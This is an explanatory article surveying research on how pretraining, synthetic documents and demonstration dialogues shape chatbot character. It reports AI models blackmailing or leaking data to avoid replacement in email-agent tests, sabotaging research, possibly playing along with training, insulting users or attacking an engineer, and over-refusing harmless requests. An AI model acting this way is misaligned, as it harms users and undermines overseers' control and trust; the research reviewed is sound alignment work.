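2. They combined five such pairs with 20 unfinished situations, and had the model continue the text. In one situation, someone who hasn't understood something basic asks Alex to explain it again.
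3. A judging model scored each continuation from 0 to 100 for the intended trait and for coherence. The researchers kept those that scored above 50 on both.
4. They averaged the activations for the continuations that showed the trait, did the same for the opposite set, and subtracted the second average from the first.

The difference, v, is a direction in the space of possible activations, known as a persona vector. To steer a model, the researchers added a multiple of it while the model was writing:

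h ← h + c × μ × v / ‖v‖

Here h is the activations at one layer, μ is their typical length in that model, and v / ‖v‖ is the direction scaled to length 1. The strength c was 0.5 for three of the traits in the base model, so the researchers added a vector half the activations' typical length.

Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, after about 13 billion of some six trillion tokens. Earlier copies of the model couldn't write coherent text that showed a trait, so the directions may have formed sooner. Steering towards evil reached its full effect almost at once, while steering towards humour still barely worked at the end of pretraining.

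Moskvoretskii and colleagues then applied the base model's directions to the finished assistant, which had gone through fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. Even directions from early in pretraining changed its replies, and later ones had more effect. As controls, the researchers tried random directions and directions computed after shuffling the labels on the continuations. The real directions had three to ten times as much effect in the copies tested, so the result wasn't a side effect of disturbing the model.

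After supervised fine-tuning, steering towards impoliteness worked less well, which the researchers attribute to the polite tone of the demonstrations. Steering towards the other three traits did not weaken at this stage. Steering towards evil and sycophancy weakened only after preference training.

The Bayes illustration would predict roughly this result. Polite demonstrations are strong evidence against a hostile speaker, but a sycophantic speaker could have written many of them. The match is only suggestive, because these scores measure how far a push can move the model, not how often it is rude or sycophantic without one. The researchers also didn't compare different sets of demonstrations.

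### What steering can prove

If a push in one direction makes replies ruder and a random push doesn't, the rest of the model must respond to that direction in a specific way. Since the directions came from the base model, later training must have kept something that pretraining put there. But the experiment doesn't show that the finished assistant relies on this direction without the push, or that demonstrations work by weakening it. Moskvoretskii and colleagues go further than their results when they conclude that later training "only tunes its volume".

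The effects were also uneven. On one set of prompts, steering raised the base model's average score for evil from 1.5 to about 13 out of 100, with a wide spread, so a minority of answers probably changed a lot while most changed little. The earliest directions had a similarity of only about 0.3 to the final ones, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. When the researchers extracted a direction for evil from dialogues and stories as well as from character descriptions, all three directions worked, but their similarity to one another was below 0.5, so there seems to be no single direction for evil.

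Most of the results held in a second model, Apertus-8B, but directions for evil taken from before the last part of pretraining had almost no effect on the finished assistant. Each test covers a single trait, while a character combines many. None of the four traits is accuracy, so the study can't show whether a model contains a separate direction for a speaker who is both courteous and accurate.

### Whether later training builds something new

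Bayes' rule can't raise a weight that starts at zero, so if later training produces a disposition that no speaker in the pretraining data had, selection among those speakers can't fully explain it. The online essay *how does reinforcement learning affect models* argues that reinforcement learning produces such dispositions, because it favours whatever strategy scores well, whether or not it fits a human-like character. The essay's main evidence is that, under enough reinforcement learning, the reasoning models write before they answer can become harder for people to read and a less faithful record of how the models reached their answers. If training only selected among human-like speakers, the reasoning should have stayed human-like.

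Marks and colleagues say it is unclear what their account predicts here, since a model may not treat its written reasoning as something the Assistant says. This uncertainty means the objection does not refute the account, but it also makes the account harder to test.

The discussion of *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) contains a similar dispute. One side argues that training a model on reasoning better than its own strengthens new circuits at the expense of more human-like ones. A defender of the persona view replies that the model itself has no values, and that training can easily move it among the characters in its data. Neither side offers measurements in this exchange.

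Experiments on whether later training can teach new abilities give mixed results. Marks and colleagues cite work by Donoway and colleagues in which small models fine-tuned on difficult chess puzzles seemed to learn the skill from scratch. They also point out that networks with no pretraining have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go through reinforcement learning alone, so goal-directed behaviour doesn't require a human character to imitate. But Guo and colleagues found that language models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their pretraining data. Marks and colleagues accept that later training can teach new skills, such as how to format commands to tools, and treat these as things the Assistant has learned to do, so the dispute is more about dispositions than skills.

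One of their own experiments counts against the simplest version of their account. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user flips a coin to choose between two tasks, and had the model write the user's next word. Heads meant a harmless question about dice, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, the base model usually chose the two about equally often. A preference that training gave the Assistant had apparently spread to text in which the Assistant wasn't speaking.

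Marks and colleagues describe a range of possibilities without committing to one. At one extreme, the model has alien aims and uses the Assistant as a mask. At the other, the model only simulates the Assistant, and all the aims belong to that character. In between, training might build a simple mechanism that switches characters. Suppose a model can write as Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or as Bob, who knows about nothing after 2020, and a developer trains it to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to write as an Alice who lies, or it might switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switched, the chatbot would still be misleading its users, even though Bob would be sincere.

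The tracing experiment is inconclusive. Reinforcement learning changed OLMo-3's four traits only slightly, but the experiment tested only the existing directions for those traits, so it couldn't detect a new one. Marks and colleagues say that their account did not seem to become a worse predictor during 2025, when developers greatly expanded later training, but this is an impression, and they accept that the account could become much less useful in future.

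The disagreement is smallest over small sets of example dialogues. Even according to the essay on reinforcement learning, a small amount of it may look like persona selection, at least on the surface. A team that only fine-tunes on a few thousand dialogues can reasonably expect to get a version of some character the base model learned in pretraining. It would have less reason to expect that character to remain after months of reinforcement learning.

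## Adding documents before the dialogues

If a chatbot's character comes partly from pretraining, a team can shape it by changing the text the model trains on before the dialogues, as well as by improving the dialogues themselves. The team usually does this by generating articles, reports and stories about the kind of assistant it wants, a method called synthetic document training. The documents look like ordinary pretraining text, and the model learns to predict them in the same way.

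### Where the dialogues run out

Polite answers about code, health and history don't show a model what to do when it runs a company's email and discovers that its owners plan to replace it. Kutasov and colleagues think a model in that position falls back on what pretraining taught it to expect of an AI in such a scene, and that much of this expectation comes from science fiction. When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, the great majority of its data on good conduct was ordinary chat without tool use. That had been enough for models that mostly chatted, but not for tests in which the model acts on its own.

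In one of their experiments, they varied only the AI's name in a test scenario about sabotaging cancer research, using either Claude or another name chosen at random. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often under the other names, although it still misbehaved fairly often as Claude. Training had apparently tied good conduct partly to a character called Claude, but the experiment doesn't show where the bad conduct came from.

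In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, varying only the text about AI. They then gave the models thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions, one harmful but tempting. Before any fine-tuning, the model trained on ordinary web text chose the harmful action 45% of the time. Filtering out most text about AI reduced this to 31%. Adding invented documents in which AIs behave well, about 1% of the training text, reduced it to 9%. On a second set of questions, for which the researchers had generated no matching documents, the invented documents reduced the rate from 40% to 6%.

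Random guessing would score 50%, so the model trained on web text showed little preference either way. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that web text makes models malicious, but good evidence that documents can change their choices. The difference remained after both models received the same fine-tuning and preference training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with the added documents chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model without them.

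### Model spec midtraining

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, combine documents and dialogues in a fixed order:

1. They write a specification, their term for a style guide, which describes the wanted behaviour and can give the reasons for it.
2. A model writes a varied collection of documents that discuss the specification.
3. They train the model on these documents after pretraining and before fine-tuning on the demonstrations.
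4. They fine-tune the model on demonstrations that follow the specification.

Researchers add the documents because demonstrations rarely settle what a model should do in situations they don't cover. Li and colleagues illustrate this with dialogues in which an assistant states cheese preferences, such as "I prefer cream cheese over Brie". An assistant might say this because it values affordable things or because it favours American things. The researchers wrote one specification that explained the preferences by affordability and another that explained them by American values. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small base model, on documents about one specification each, then fine-tuned both on the same cheese dialogues.

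The first model then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion. The second gave more pro-American answers to questions about economics and culture. Copies trained on the documents but not the cheese dialogues showed the values less strongly, so the dialogues contributed too. The pattern held across four training runs.

The Bayes illustration of character selection gives one way to understand this. Polite dialogues couldn't shift the 1:4 odds between an accurate speaker and a careless one, but training on documents first can change those odds. If the documents had moved them to 4:1, the probability of the accurate speaker would have been about 80% after the same polite dialogues.

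The curated reply to the angry CSV user, which ignores the insults and explains the error, is ambiguous in the same way as the cheese dialogues. One person might write it out of respect for someone who has lost three hours, and another because they believe customers may say whatever they like. These two writers would reply differently once the user insisted on something false, and a document can explain which of them the assistant should resemble.

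Li and colleagues also tried the method on more serious conduct. Their specification explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why a model with limited information should distrust the idea that the end justifies the means. It also drew on Buddhist thought about impermanence. Each demonstration had one user message and one reply. In the tests, the model works as a company's email agent, finds out that it may be replaced, and can prevent this by leaking data or endangering an employee.

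| Training | Misconduct, Qwen2.5-32B | Misconduct, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor demonstrations added | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations that include written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

Combining documents and dialogues worked far better than using either alone. The result is more impressive because the dialogues were very unlike the tests. The documents were closer to the tests, since the specification dealt directly with self-preservation, the temptation in the tests. A specification about honesty in general might have helped less.

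The order of training in these tests also differed from the standard method. The email tests used models that had already been trained to chat, according to a reply written on behalf of the researchers below the forum version of *Model Spec Midtraining*. One commenter worried that a model with an established identity might take the documents as a description of what its developers want to see, and play along. The reply accepted that a capable model might later recognise such documents as synthetic, even if it had read them as a base model, and suggested making them more realistic and diverse. A model could get a low misconduct score either because it has adopted the values or because it is playing along.

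How much the documents help depends on how many demonstrations follow them. Li and colleagues kept the documents at 41 million tokens and varied the demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000. Adding documents lowered misconduct at every size of demonstration set. With them, Qwen2.5 needed about a fortieth as many demonstrations to reach the same result. Qwen3 needed about a sixtieth as many when the demonstrations had no written reasoning, and a tenth when they did. With the largest sets of demonstrations that included reasoning, Qwen3 did about as well without the documents. Both versions were near zero misconduct, so a harder test might still have found a difference. These comparisons used one training run each, but they suggest that documents help most when demonstrations are few.

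### Bare rules, explained rules and more rules

Li and colleagues also tested Anthropic's claim that reasons work better than bare rules, using three specifications built on the same five rules. The first contained only the rules. The second added the values and motives behind each rule, and the third split each rule into many subrules until it was as long as the second. They trained Qwen models on equal amounts of text about each specification, then on demonstrations.

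Both additions lowered misconduct compared with the bare rules. The explanations did better against a failure that the researchers call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify something harmful:

| Specification | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5 | Policy misuse, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Five rules | 20% | 6% |
| Five rules with many subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Five rules with explanations | 2% | 0% |

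Because the two longer specifications were the same length, extra text alone can't explain the difference between them. The result supports Anthropic's claim on this type of test, though it also shows that detailed rules are much better than nothing. For the PALMS question about the scar, a subrule about violence at home would have been enough, but it might not have covered a user who asks how to hide an injury to a child.

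### Stories and documents about the constitution

Anthropic has used similar documents in training its own models. In their first experiment with stories, Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on 14 million tokens of fiction about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, then fine-tuned it on ordinary chat transcripts. They trained a second model the same way but without the stories. The model trained on the stories misbehaved significantly less, even though the stories weren't about blackmail or the other test scenarios.

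A larger collection, which combined stories with documents about the constitution, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. Another mixture of over 300 million tokens reduced it from over 60% to 25%, and the rate was still falling at 350 million tokens. These results aren't directly comparable to the 1% that Anthropic reached with advice dialogues, because Anthropic started with a finished chatbot that already misbehaved much less. The documents were used to train base models, which afterwards received only a little general chat training.

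To get variety at this scale, the researchers had Claude list about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and split each into subtypes. One subtype was a French podcast known for its scepticism about AI progress. Claude then wrote several documents for each of the several thousand subtypes, and a fresh copy of Claude reviewed and rewrote them. The researchers asked for some critical and some neutral documents, and told Claude not to invent facts about the constitution. To avoid repetition, they also banned common names such as Chen and Sarah. The best documents either imitated pretraining material or discussed the constitution openly, as a student might in a report on their country's constitution.

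Another set of about 12,000 stories is the most relevant to a chatbot's manner. In these the AI keeps healthy boundaries, copes with self-criticism and stays calm in difficult conversations, and the narration describes its thoughts. Many simply depict a hard conversation with a user. Adding them to the other documents reduced blackmail and other misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers don't know whether the psychological theme mattered or whether any stories about kind, ethical AIs would have done the same. They also didn't measure whether the model became more pleasant to talk to.

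In the example of the CSV user, such a story might follow a support assistant through a bad afternoon and explain why it answers the question and ignores the insult. A demonstration contains only the reply, so the model has to infer the reason.

Anthropic also checked whether the effect survives reinforcement learning. It took four copies of a small Claude model, three of them already trained on constitutional documents, and ran reinforcement learning on all four with tasks designed to reduce harmful behaviour. The benefits of the documents persisted. But these tasks rewarded the same kind of conduct the documents described, so training that rewards only correct code or successful sales would be a harder test. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* cites OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) for the point that reinforcement learning can erode good conduct.

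### Facts in documents, habits in dialogues

Anthropic could have put the same information into dialogues. To test this alternative, Kutasov and colleagues converted each set of documents into chats. Claude wrote a question that a user might reasonably ask about the assistant's values, and the assistant's answer was a lightly reworded version of the document. They then trained separate models on the documents and the chats.

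The models trained on documents recalled the constitution better and made up less about it. On open-ended questions about values, which depend more on behaviour, documents did only slightly better than dialogues. The researchers suggest that a base model already learns facts from documents, whereas chat mostly teaches it how to use what it knows. A dialogue that states an unfamiliar fact might teach the model that fact, but it might also teach it that the assistant makes things up when asked about that subject.

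Knowing the constitution didn't guarantee that the model applied it to itself. After the document training, its answers to "what does Claude think" differed from its answers to "what do you think". Training on high-quality dialogues about the model's values didn't close this gap, which was still present in the released Claude Opus 4.5.

### Reflections throughout pretraining

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* proposes to address this by having the desired character speak in its own voice from the beginning. The researchers chose 51.4 million documents, about 10% of their pretraining collection. Half of the tokens came from text that an automatic classifier had marked as harmful, and the rest came from a random sample of harmless text. A model given a written constitution then added a short comment to each document. The comments average 53 tokens, are written in the first person, respond only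 to the text before them and cite relevant articles of the constitution. A special marker shows where the speaker changes.

For example, a page of bad advice might be interrupted halfway by a comment from the future assistant explaining what is wrong with it. The comments total about 2.7 billion tokens, or 0.55% of the training text. The model learns to predict both the comments and the documents, including the harmful ones.

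The researchers compared models that received the comments throughout pretraining, only in its final stage, at both points or not at all. The early and late versions trained on the same comments, so the comparison mainly tests timing. They ran it at two sizes. This is how many percentage points better the early version did than the late one:

| Test | 1.7 billion weights, 100 billion tokens | 3 billion weights, 500 billion tokens |
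|---|---|---|
| Avoiding the risky option in unfamiliar moral dilemmas | About 4 | 19 |
| Harder questions about the constitution | About 7 | 14 |

At the larger size, models with early comments ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values. All the other models, including the one with late comments, put learning and creativity first. But the model with late comments did as well as the early version, or slightly better, at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to trick a model into helping with something harmful.

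The first-person voice seems to matter. In smaller trials, third-person comments and plain summaries barely improved results on the constitution questions. Commenting on only harmful or only harmless documents also worked less well than commenting on both.

### Dialogues that match the character

Fine-tuning then has to connect the assistant with the character from the comments. The researchers created 300,000 short dialogues for this, mostly replies to real users' messages from WildChat. The model that had written the comments also wrote the replies, following the same constitution and including a first-person reflection. When the researchers kept the messages but used the replies from the original datasets, the benefit in the moral dilemmas disappeared. Results on the constitution questions and resistance to jailbreaks depended much less on whether the replies matched the comments.

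To test whether the character came from pretraining, the researchers removed every dialogue that cited a particular article of the constitution and fine-tuned on the rest. A model without the comments never cited the missing article. The model with early comments had seen the article only in pretraining, but as an assistant it still cited the article 21% as often as it did after fine-tuning on all the dialogues.

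Further training can easily weaken this connection. The researchers continued training the finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples, as a company might when adapting a chatbot to its own field. On one set of plainly harmful requests, the models' compliance rate rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Their scores on values also fell, although the models with early comments kept their lead. When the researchers mixed in 3,000 of the original safety dialogues, equal to 5% of the chemistry set, harmful compliance returned to about 2% and the scores on values recovered. Anyone fine-tuning an existing chatbot can take the same precaution with little extra data.

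The paper's conclusion that later training "cannot install values that were not learned in pretraining" goes further than its evidence allows. The largest model had 3 billion weights, far fewer than current commercial models, and the researchers used no reinforcement learning. They measured values by comparing the probabilities that each model gave to the available options, because such small models often hedged or refused in their written answers. A model can give the better option a higher probability on such a test and still write a poor reply when someone asks for advice.

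### Early or late

Tice and colleagues found much less benefit from starting early. After fine-tuning, a model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs throughout pretraining chose the harmful action 13.2% of the time. A model trained on them only in an extra stage at the end of pretraining did so 15.2% of the time, with about a tenth as many synthetic tokens. Before fine-tuning, adding the documents late had produced the larger change.

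The two studies used different materials and tests, so they may both be right. Tice and colleagues used documents that describe AIs in situations much like those in the test questions, and adding such documents late in training may be enough for those questions. The comments in the other study respond to text on every subject, and the dilemmas were unlike anything in training. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), which trained Llama 3.1 8B on invented documents about compassion, notes that material a model reads last may have more influence, but that spreading it throughout pretraining might achieve more overall.

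Research on specialist subjects adds another consideration, the size of the collection. Baek and colleagues (2026), in *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, used sets of about 300 million tokens on chemistry, music notation and mathematical proofs. They mixed each set into 200 billion tokens of pretraining, then fine-tuned on it as usual. The number of times the model reads the whole set is

E = T × δ / D

where T is the number of pretraining tokens, δ is the share taken from the specialist set and D is the size of that set. At a share of 5%, the model reads it about 33 times.

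Compared with fine-tuning alone, early mixing lowered the loss on unseen specialist text by 0.8% to 2.0%. Ordinary pretraining needed up to 1.75 times as many tokens to reach the same loss. On proofs, a model with 1 billion weights and early mixing beat a model with 3 billion weights without it. Models with early mixing also forgot less general knowledge during fine-tuning. Mixing general text back into the fine-tuning data helped, but didn't make up for the lack of early mixing.

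Smaller sets gave a different result. With 30 million tokens of music, it was better to wait until the last 20 billion tokens of pretraining and use a share of 1%, which means about seven readings. With 3 million tokens, even this came to 67 readings, and the model began to memorise the set instead of learning from it. Baek and colleagues describe the loss on unseen text as the sum of two curves:

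L(T) = A × T^(−a) + C + G × T^g

The first two terms are the loss on the training text, which keeps falling towards C. The last term is the gap between the loss on training text and the loss on unseen text, which grows as training repeats the set. Every constant except A depends on the share δ. A large share is best for a short run because the first term falls quickly, but in a long run the growing gap offsets this benefit.

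Most dialogue corpora in this field are on the small side of that divide. The replies in LIMA's 1,000 examples total roughly 0.7 million tokens. If they made up just 0.1% of 200 billion tokens of pretraining, a model would read them almost 300 times. Anthropic's advice dialogues, at 3 million tokens, are as small as the smallest music set. Such sets belong at the end of training. Generated documents can avoid this repetition, because a model can turn a 35,000-token constitution into 300 million tokens of text that hardly repeats itself. These conclusions are extrapolated from chemistry and music, and none of the studies tested whether manners follow the same curve.

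Midtraining is a compromise between the two positions. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) describes it as easing the transition from general text to specialised material, so that fine-tuning has to change the model less.

A more radical option is to put the dialogues themselves into pretraining. In *FineInstructions*, Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026) turned real users' questions into about 18 million templates, matched these to web documents and generated over a billion pairs of instructions and answers. A model pretrained only on these pairs gave better replies than one pretrained on the same number of tokens from the original documents. At least 80% of each answer is copied from its document, so the answers can carry over a source's mistakes and some of its tone. A team would still need to check what kind of assistant the pairs demonstrate.

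### Cost and reversibility

Tice and colleagues report that each of their full training runs took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a processor widely used for AI. Their late version added 1 billion tokens to a run of 550 billion. If computing time is proportional to tokens, that extra stage took less than 40 hours. Generating the documents and repeating the fine-tuning afterwards take more time, but the total is still far less than for a full run.

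| What the team changes | Main costs | What it must repeat to change its mind |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogues only | Writing and checking the dialogues, and a short training run | Fine-tuning |
| Documents after pretraining, then dialogues | Generating tens or hundreds of millions of tokens, and a somewhat longer run | Document training and fine-tuning, from a saved base model |
| Text throughout pretraining, then dialogues | Generating billions of tokens, and a full pretraining run | Everything |

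Adding documents can also make a model slightly less capable. In experiments by Tice and colleagues, models trained on them scored between 2 and 4 percentage points lower on average across seven standard tests. There was only one run of each kind, so some of the drop may be due to chance.

The ability to revise a model's training matters because style guides change. If a company had included the February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec in its pretraining data, by October it would have had to choose between an expensive new run and a model trained on an outdated guide. Values learned early are attractive because they persist, but any mistakes in them would persist too.

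Early material may not always be harder to remove. Tice and colleagues also trained a model on documents about badly behaved AIs throughout pretraining. After fine-tuning, it chose the harmful action less often than the model trained on ordinary web text. When they added such documents only near the end of pretraining, some of the harm lasted. One possible explanation is that a model with a clear idea of bad conduct is easier to train away from it.

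A team that doesn't pretrain its own models must choose between the first two rows of the table. If testers find the chatbot curt with beginners, the obvious remedy is to add more dialogues with beginners, and the team can see within days whether they worked. Documents make more sense when the chatbot behaves well in every situation the dialogues cover but badly in others, or when the team needs to teach it what its style guide contains. Both kinds of data can come from the same guide, and the cheese experiment is a good reason to write the documents first, since writing them forces the team to decide what the dialogues should demonstrate.

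## Hostile, dismissive and over-cautious replies

Training on either dialogues or documents can make a chatbot more courteous, but it can still fail in several ways, and fixing one failure can cause another. A chatbot could reply badly in at least four ways to this invented message: "my flatmate is a pig, he left fish in the fridge for a week. how do i kill the smell".

| Failure | Example reply |
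|---|---|
| Insulting the user | "You live there too. Try cleaning it for once." |
| Agreeing with the user's abuse | "He really is a pig. Some people are just disgusting." |
| Brushing the question aside | "Let's talk about something more cheerful!" |
| Refusing a harmless request | "I can't help with killing." |

A good reply would tell the user to throw out the fish and wash the shelves with warm water and baking soda, and would not mention the flatmate.

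Suppose testers find that the chatbot insults people, and the team adds 500 dialogues in which a user writes something abusive and the assistant politely changes the subject. These dialogues also teach the model to change the subject whenever it sees abusive words, so a user who calls their flatmate a pig and asks a question about the fridge may not get an answer. If the team had instead written replies that take the angry user's side, the model might have learned to join in against the flatmate. Similarly, training on refusals of violent requests could make the model refuse harmless questions that contain the word "kill". The team also needs examples in which the same alarming words appear and the assistant answers the question.

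*SAFETYKIT* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2022), a set of tests for chatbots, calls the first failure the instigator effect and the second the yea-sayer effect. A detector that checks each reply on its own can easily miss the second, because "I agree" is offensive only when it answers something offensive.

### Chatbots trained on Reddit

Much of the early evidence comes from chatbots trained on social media. DialoGPT was trained on 147 million comment threads from Reddit, and Facebook's BlenderBot on 1.5 billion Reddit examples. BlenderBot's developers then fine-tuned it on a much smaller set of conversations between paid workers, written to show empathy, knowledge and an engaging personality.

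Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, had these bots reply to Reddit conversations and ran the replies through an automatic classifier. It flagged about a fifth of DialoGPT's replies as unsafe, compared with 16.5% of the replies people had written. Fine-tuning a BlenderBot with 2.7 billion weights on the polite conversations roughly halved its rate, from 19.3% to 10.0%.

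Fine-tuning on curated dialogues did not make BlenderBot's replies more acceptable when users set out to provoke it. In 180 such conversations, human judges found 55% of the fine-tuned model's replies acceptable, compared with 57% for the version trained only on Reddit. The paid workers who wrote the dialogues had mostly been pleasant to each other, so the demonstrations included very few examples of how to answer an abusive user. In one case, a user wrote that women belong in the home. BlenderBot agreed ("They sure do"), while DialoGPT told the user, "You belong in a museum."

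In *Just Say No*, Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) found that DialoGPT and GPT-3 were both almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with an inoffensive one. This tendency probably came from Reddit. The researchers paid workers to label 2,000 Reddit threads, and about 42% of people's replies to offensive comments agreed with the comment, compared with 13% of replies to inoffensive ones. The researchers suggest that people who disagree with an offensive comment often don't bother to answer it.

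DialoGPT's developers removed threads containing offensive phrases from its training data, which mainly stopped it swearing. Only 3% of its offensive replies contained a term from a list of profanities, compared with 66% of Reddit users' offensive replies. The bot still made personal attacks without swearing. The best fix that Baheti and colleagues tried reduced agreement with offensive comments by 19% and offensive replies by 29%.

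Dinan and colleagues later gave the bots 510 hateful statements about groups of people. A classifier that takes the conversation into account flagged 72% of DialoGPT's replies and 25% of BlenderBot's. DialoGPT was trained on Reddit conversations, and more than half of its replies began with a remark about not knowing why the user was "being downvoted".

### Repairs tested in 2020

Xu and colleagues tried several ways to make BlenderBot safer. The first added a separate classifier that checks both the user's message and the bot's draft reply. If either looks unsafe, the software sends a fixed sentence offering to change the subject to a randomly chosen topic.

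They also tried putting the same behaviour into the demonstrations. Wherever the classifier flagged a message or its reply in the training data, they replaced the reply with an offer to change the subject. After fine-tuning on these examples, the bot no longer needed the classifier.

| Repair | Acceptable replies when provoked | People who preferred it to the original bot | Changes of subject in friendly chat |
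|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | – | – |
| Changed demonstrations | 75.6% | 46% | 0.0% |
| Separate classifier | 87.2% | 45% | 2.6% |
| Separate classifier, also trained on provocative conversations | 94.4% | 47% | 0.3% |
| Filter for sensitive topics, such as politics and medicine | 73.3% | 37% | 8.0% |

Only the topic filter made the bot clearly less appealing. The other differences in preference could be due to chance. The most effective classifier was trained on about 5,000 conversations in which paid workers tried to make bots misbehave.

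Changing the demonstrations helped a lot, but the same classifier worked better as a separate check than as a source of examples. Other methods helped less. Blocking a list of bad words barely reduced the share of replies flagged, because the bot could still be offensive using permitted words. Removing unsafe examples from the pretraining data of a smaller bot cut that share from 15.9% to 5.8%. Removing only the posts of frequent offenders cut it less, to 11.1%, because many people who are usually civil are sometimes rude. Xu and colleagues also warn that a model trained without examples of abuse may respond to it badly, and may copy it.

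The judges in the main test counted a change of subject as acceptable, so the test rewarded dismissive replies. In one published training example, a user writes, "I hate everyone. Acceptable?" The original answer was "I accept that I hate you too." The replacement removes the insult and offers to talk about Party City, a chain of party shops, but it does not address the possibility that the user may be lonely or upset.

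The bot with modified demonstrations changed the subject in response to 66% of Reddit conversations. Another version, which had seen these examples from the start of pretraining, did so 97% of the time, although the classifier had flagged only about 30% of the Reddit data. Neither version did this in friendly chat, so testing only with friendly users would have missed the problem.

Meta's BlenderBot 3, released in 2022, still behaved in this way. A Cambridge engineer, writing in The Conversation, described giving it a racist claim about Black people. It replied that it didn't know about that and asked what the user did to relax. The engineer and a student had fine-tuned another model on a tiny set of replies that challenge hate speech, and that model answered that there was no evidence for the claim. The article gives examples but no success rate.

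It is less clear what an assistant should say to someone who insults it. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment in which avoiding the subject was the best way to prevent further abuse, while Dinan and colleagues cite a later one in which empathetic replies worked better. The user with the CSV error is easier to answer, because that message contains a question the assistant can help with.

### Hostile replies from deployed assistants

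Microsoft's Bing Chat in February 2023 and Google's Gemini in November 2024 are well-known cases of assistants becoming hostile to their users. A more recent case closely resembles the CSV example. In January 2026, someone asked Yuanbao, an assistant made by the Chinese company Tencent, to fix a sticker feature that had stopped responding to double-clicks. *AI chatbot insults user, calling request ‘stupid’ and saying ‘get lost’* (Capital FM, 2026) reports that the insults appeared abruptly during the troubleshooting.

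The Russian news agency TASS reported in *Tencent извинилась перед пользователем за хамство от ИИ-помощника* that Yuanbao also accused the user of wasting other people's time every day. The published screenshots showed only ordinary requests to edit code. Tencent apologised, called the replies a rare anomaly, and said that neither the user's actions nor a human employee had caused them.

*중텐센트 AI, 작업수정 5차례 지시했더니 “개XX” 욕설 내놔* (김, 2026) describes a similar case from February, in which a lawyer in Xi'an was using Yuanbao to make a New Year greeting. After five unsatisfactory revisions, the lawyer harshly criticised the design, and the next version had an obscene insult in place of the greeting. Tencent again blamed an abnormal output, this time in the processing of the conversation.

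Neither explanation identifies a cause. "Fix it yourself" is a common reply on bad-tempered forums, and in ordinary text an argument over repeated revisions makes an angry response more likely. Both cases could therefore reflect patterns learned in pretraining that later training failed to suppress. They could also come from a faulty update or an error in how the software assembled the conversation. These reports don't show that Tencent's demonstrations were to blame, and a few screenshots cannot show how often such replies occur.

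In January 2024, a customer got delivery company DPD's support chatbot to swear and to write a poem about how bad the company was. TechRadar's *A customer managed to get the DPD AI chatbot to swear* reports that DPD blamed an update made the day before. If the update was the cause, a company needs to repeat its tests after every change to the software, even when the model and its demonstrations stay the same.

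Hostility can also appear outside a conversation. The News International's *Can AI bully humans?*, which relies on reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*, describes an AI agent that published a post criticising a volunteer engineer's judgement in personal terms after the engineer rejected its code in February 2026. The agent apologised hours later. According to the article, the agent acted without human instructions, but the article doesn't explain how the agent's makers had trained it. Demonstrations of polite answers to users may do little to prepare a model for a situation like this.

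### Refusal examples and over-refusal

LIMA's 1,000 examples included only 13 refusals, too few to make the model reliably cautious. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) added a few hundred safety demonstrations to the data for fine-tuning models such as LLaMA. These were just 3% of the examples, but they made the models substantially safer without significantly lowering their scores on standard tests of ability.

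Models trained on too many safety examples began to refuse safe requests that superficially resembled dangerous ones, which Bianchi and colleagues call exaggerated safety. If a refusal follows every training message containing "kill", a model can achieve a low loss by reacting to the word alone.

Over-refusal was still common in 2026, at least in biology. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested leading models with research prompts at several levels of risk. Overall, the models complied fully with 52.8% of the prompts, complied partly with 15.8% and refused 30.2%. Most of the remaining attempts produced no usable response. Three models refused more than half of the lowest-risk prompts, which the researchers had written as legitimate research requests.

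One of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, refused 57.9% of these harmless prompts but only 51.9% of the borderline ones. A cautious model should refuse more often as the risk rises, so this pattern suggests that it was reacting to something other than danger. A single refusal rate is therefore a poor measure of safety, and developers need separate rates for harmful and harmless requests.

Developers are especially cautious about biology, so these rates probably don't apply to everyday questions. The figures also don't show whether the refusals came from demonstrations, reinforcement learning or a separate filter.

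### Drift during a conversation

A model can behave well early in a conversation and badly later. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied this in three open models with 27 to 70 billion weights. They had each model answer 240 questions as itself and in 275 roles, such as a consultant, a bard and a ghost. As with persona vectors, they subtracted one set of average activations from another, here the average for the roles from the average for the model as itself. This gives a direction they call the Assistant Axis. The higher a reply's position along it, the closer the model is to its usual character.

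They then had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed close to their usual character when the subject was coding or writing, but moved much further from it when the user talked about emotional problems or pressed them about their own awareness.

The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, so the length of the conversation doesn't seem to be the main cause. In one conversation, a model playing a criminal character consistently gave harmful information at first. The user then asked for some ordinary explanations, which brought the model back towards its usual character, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs.

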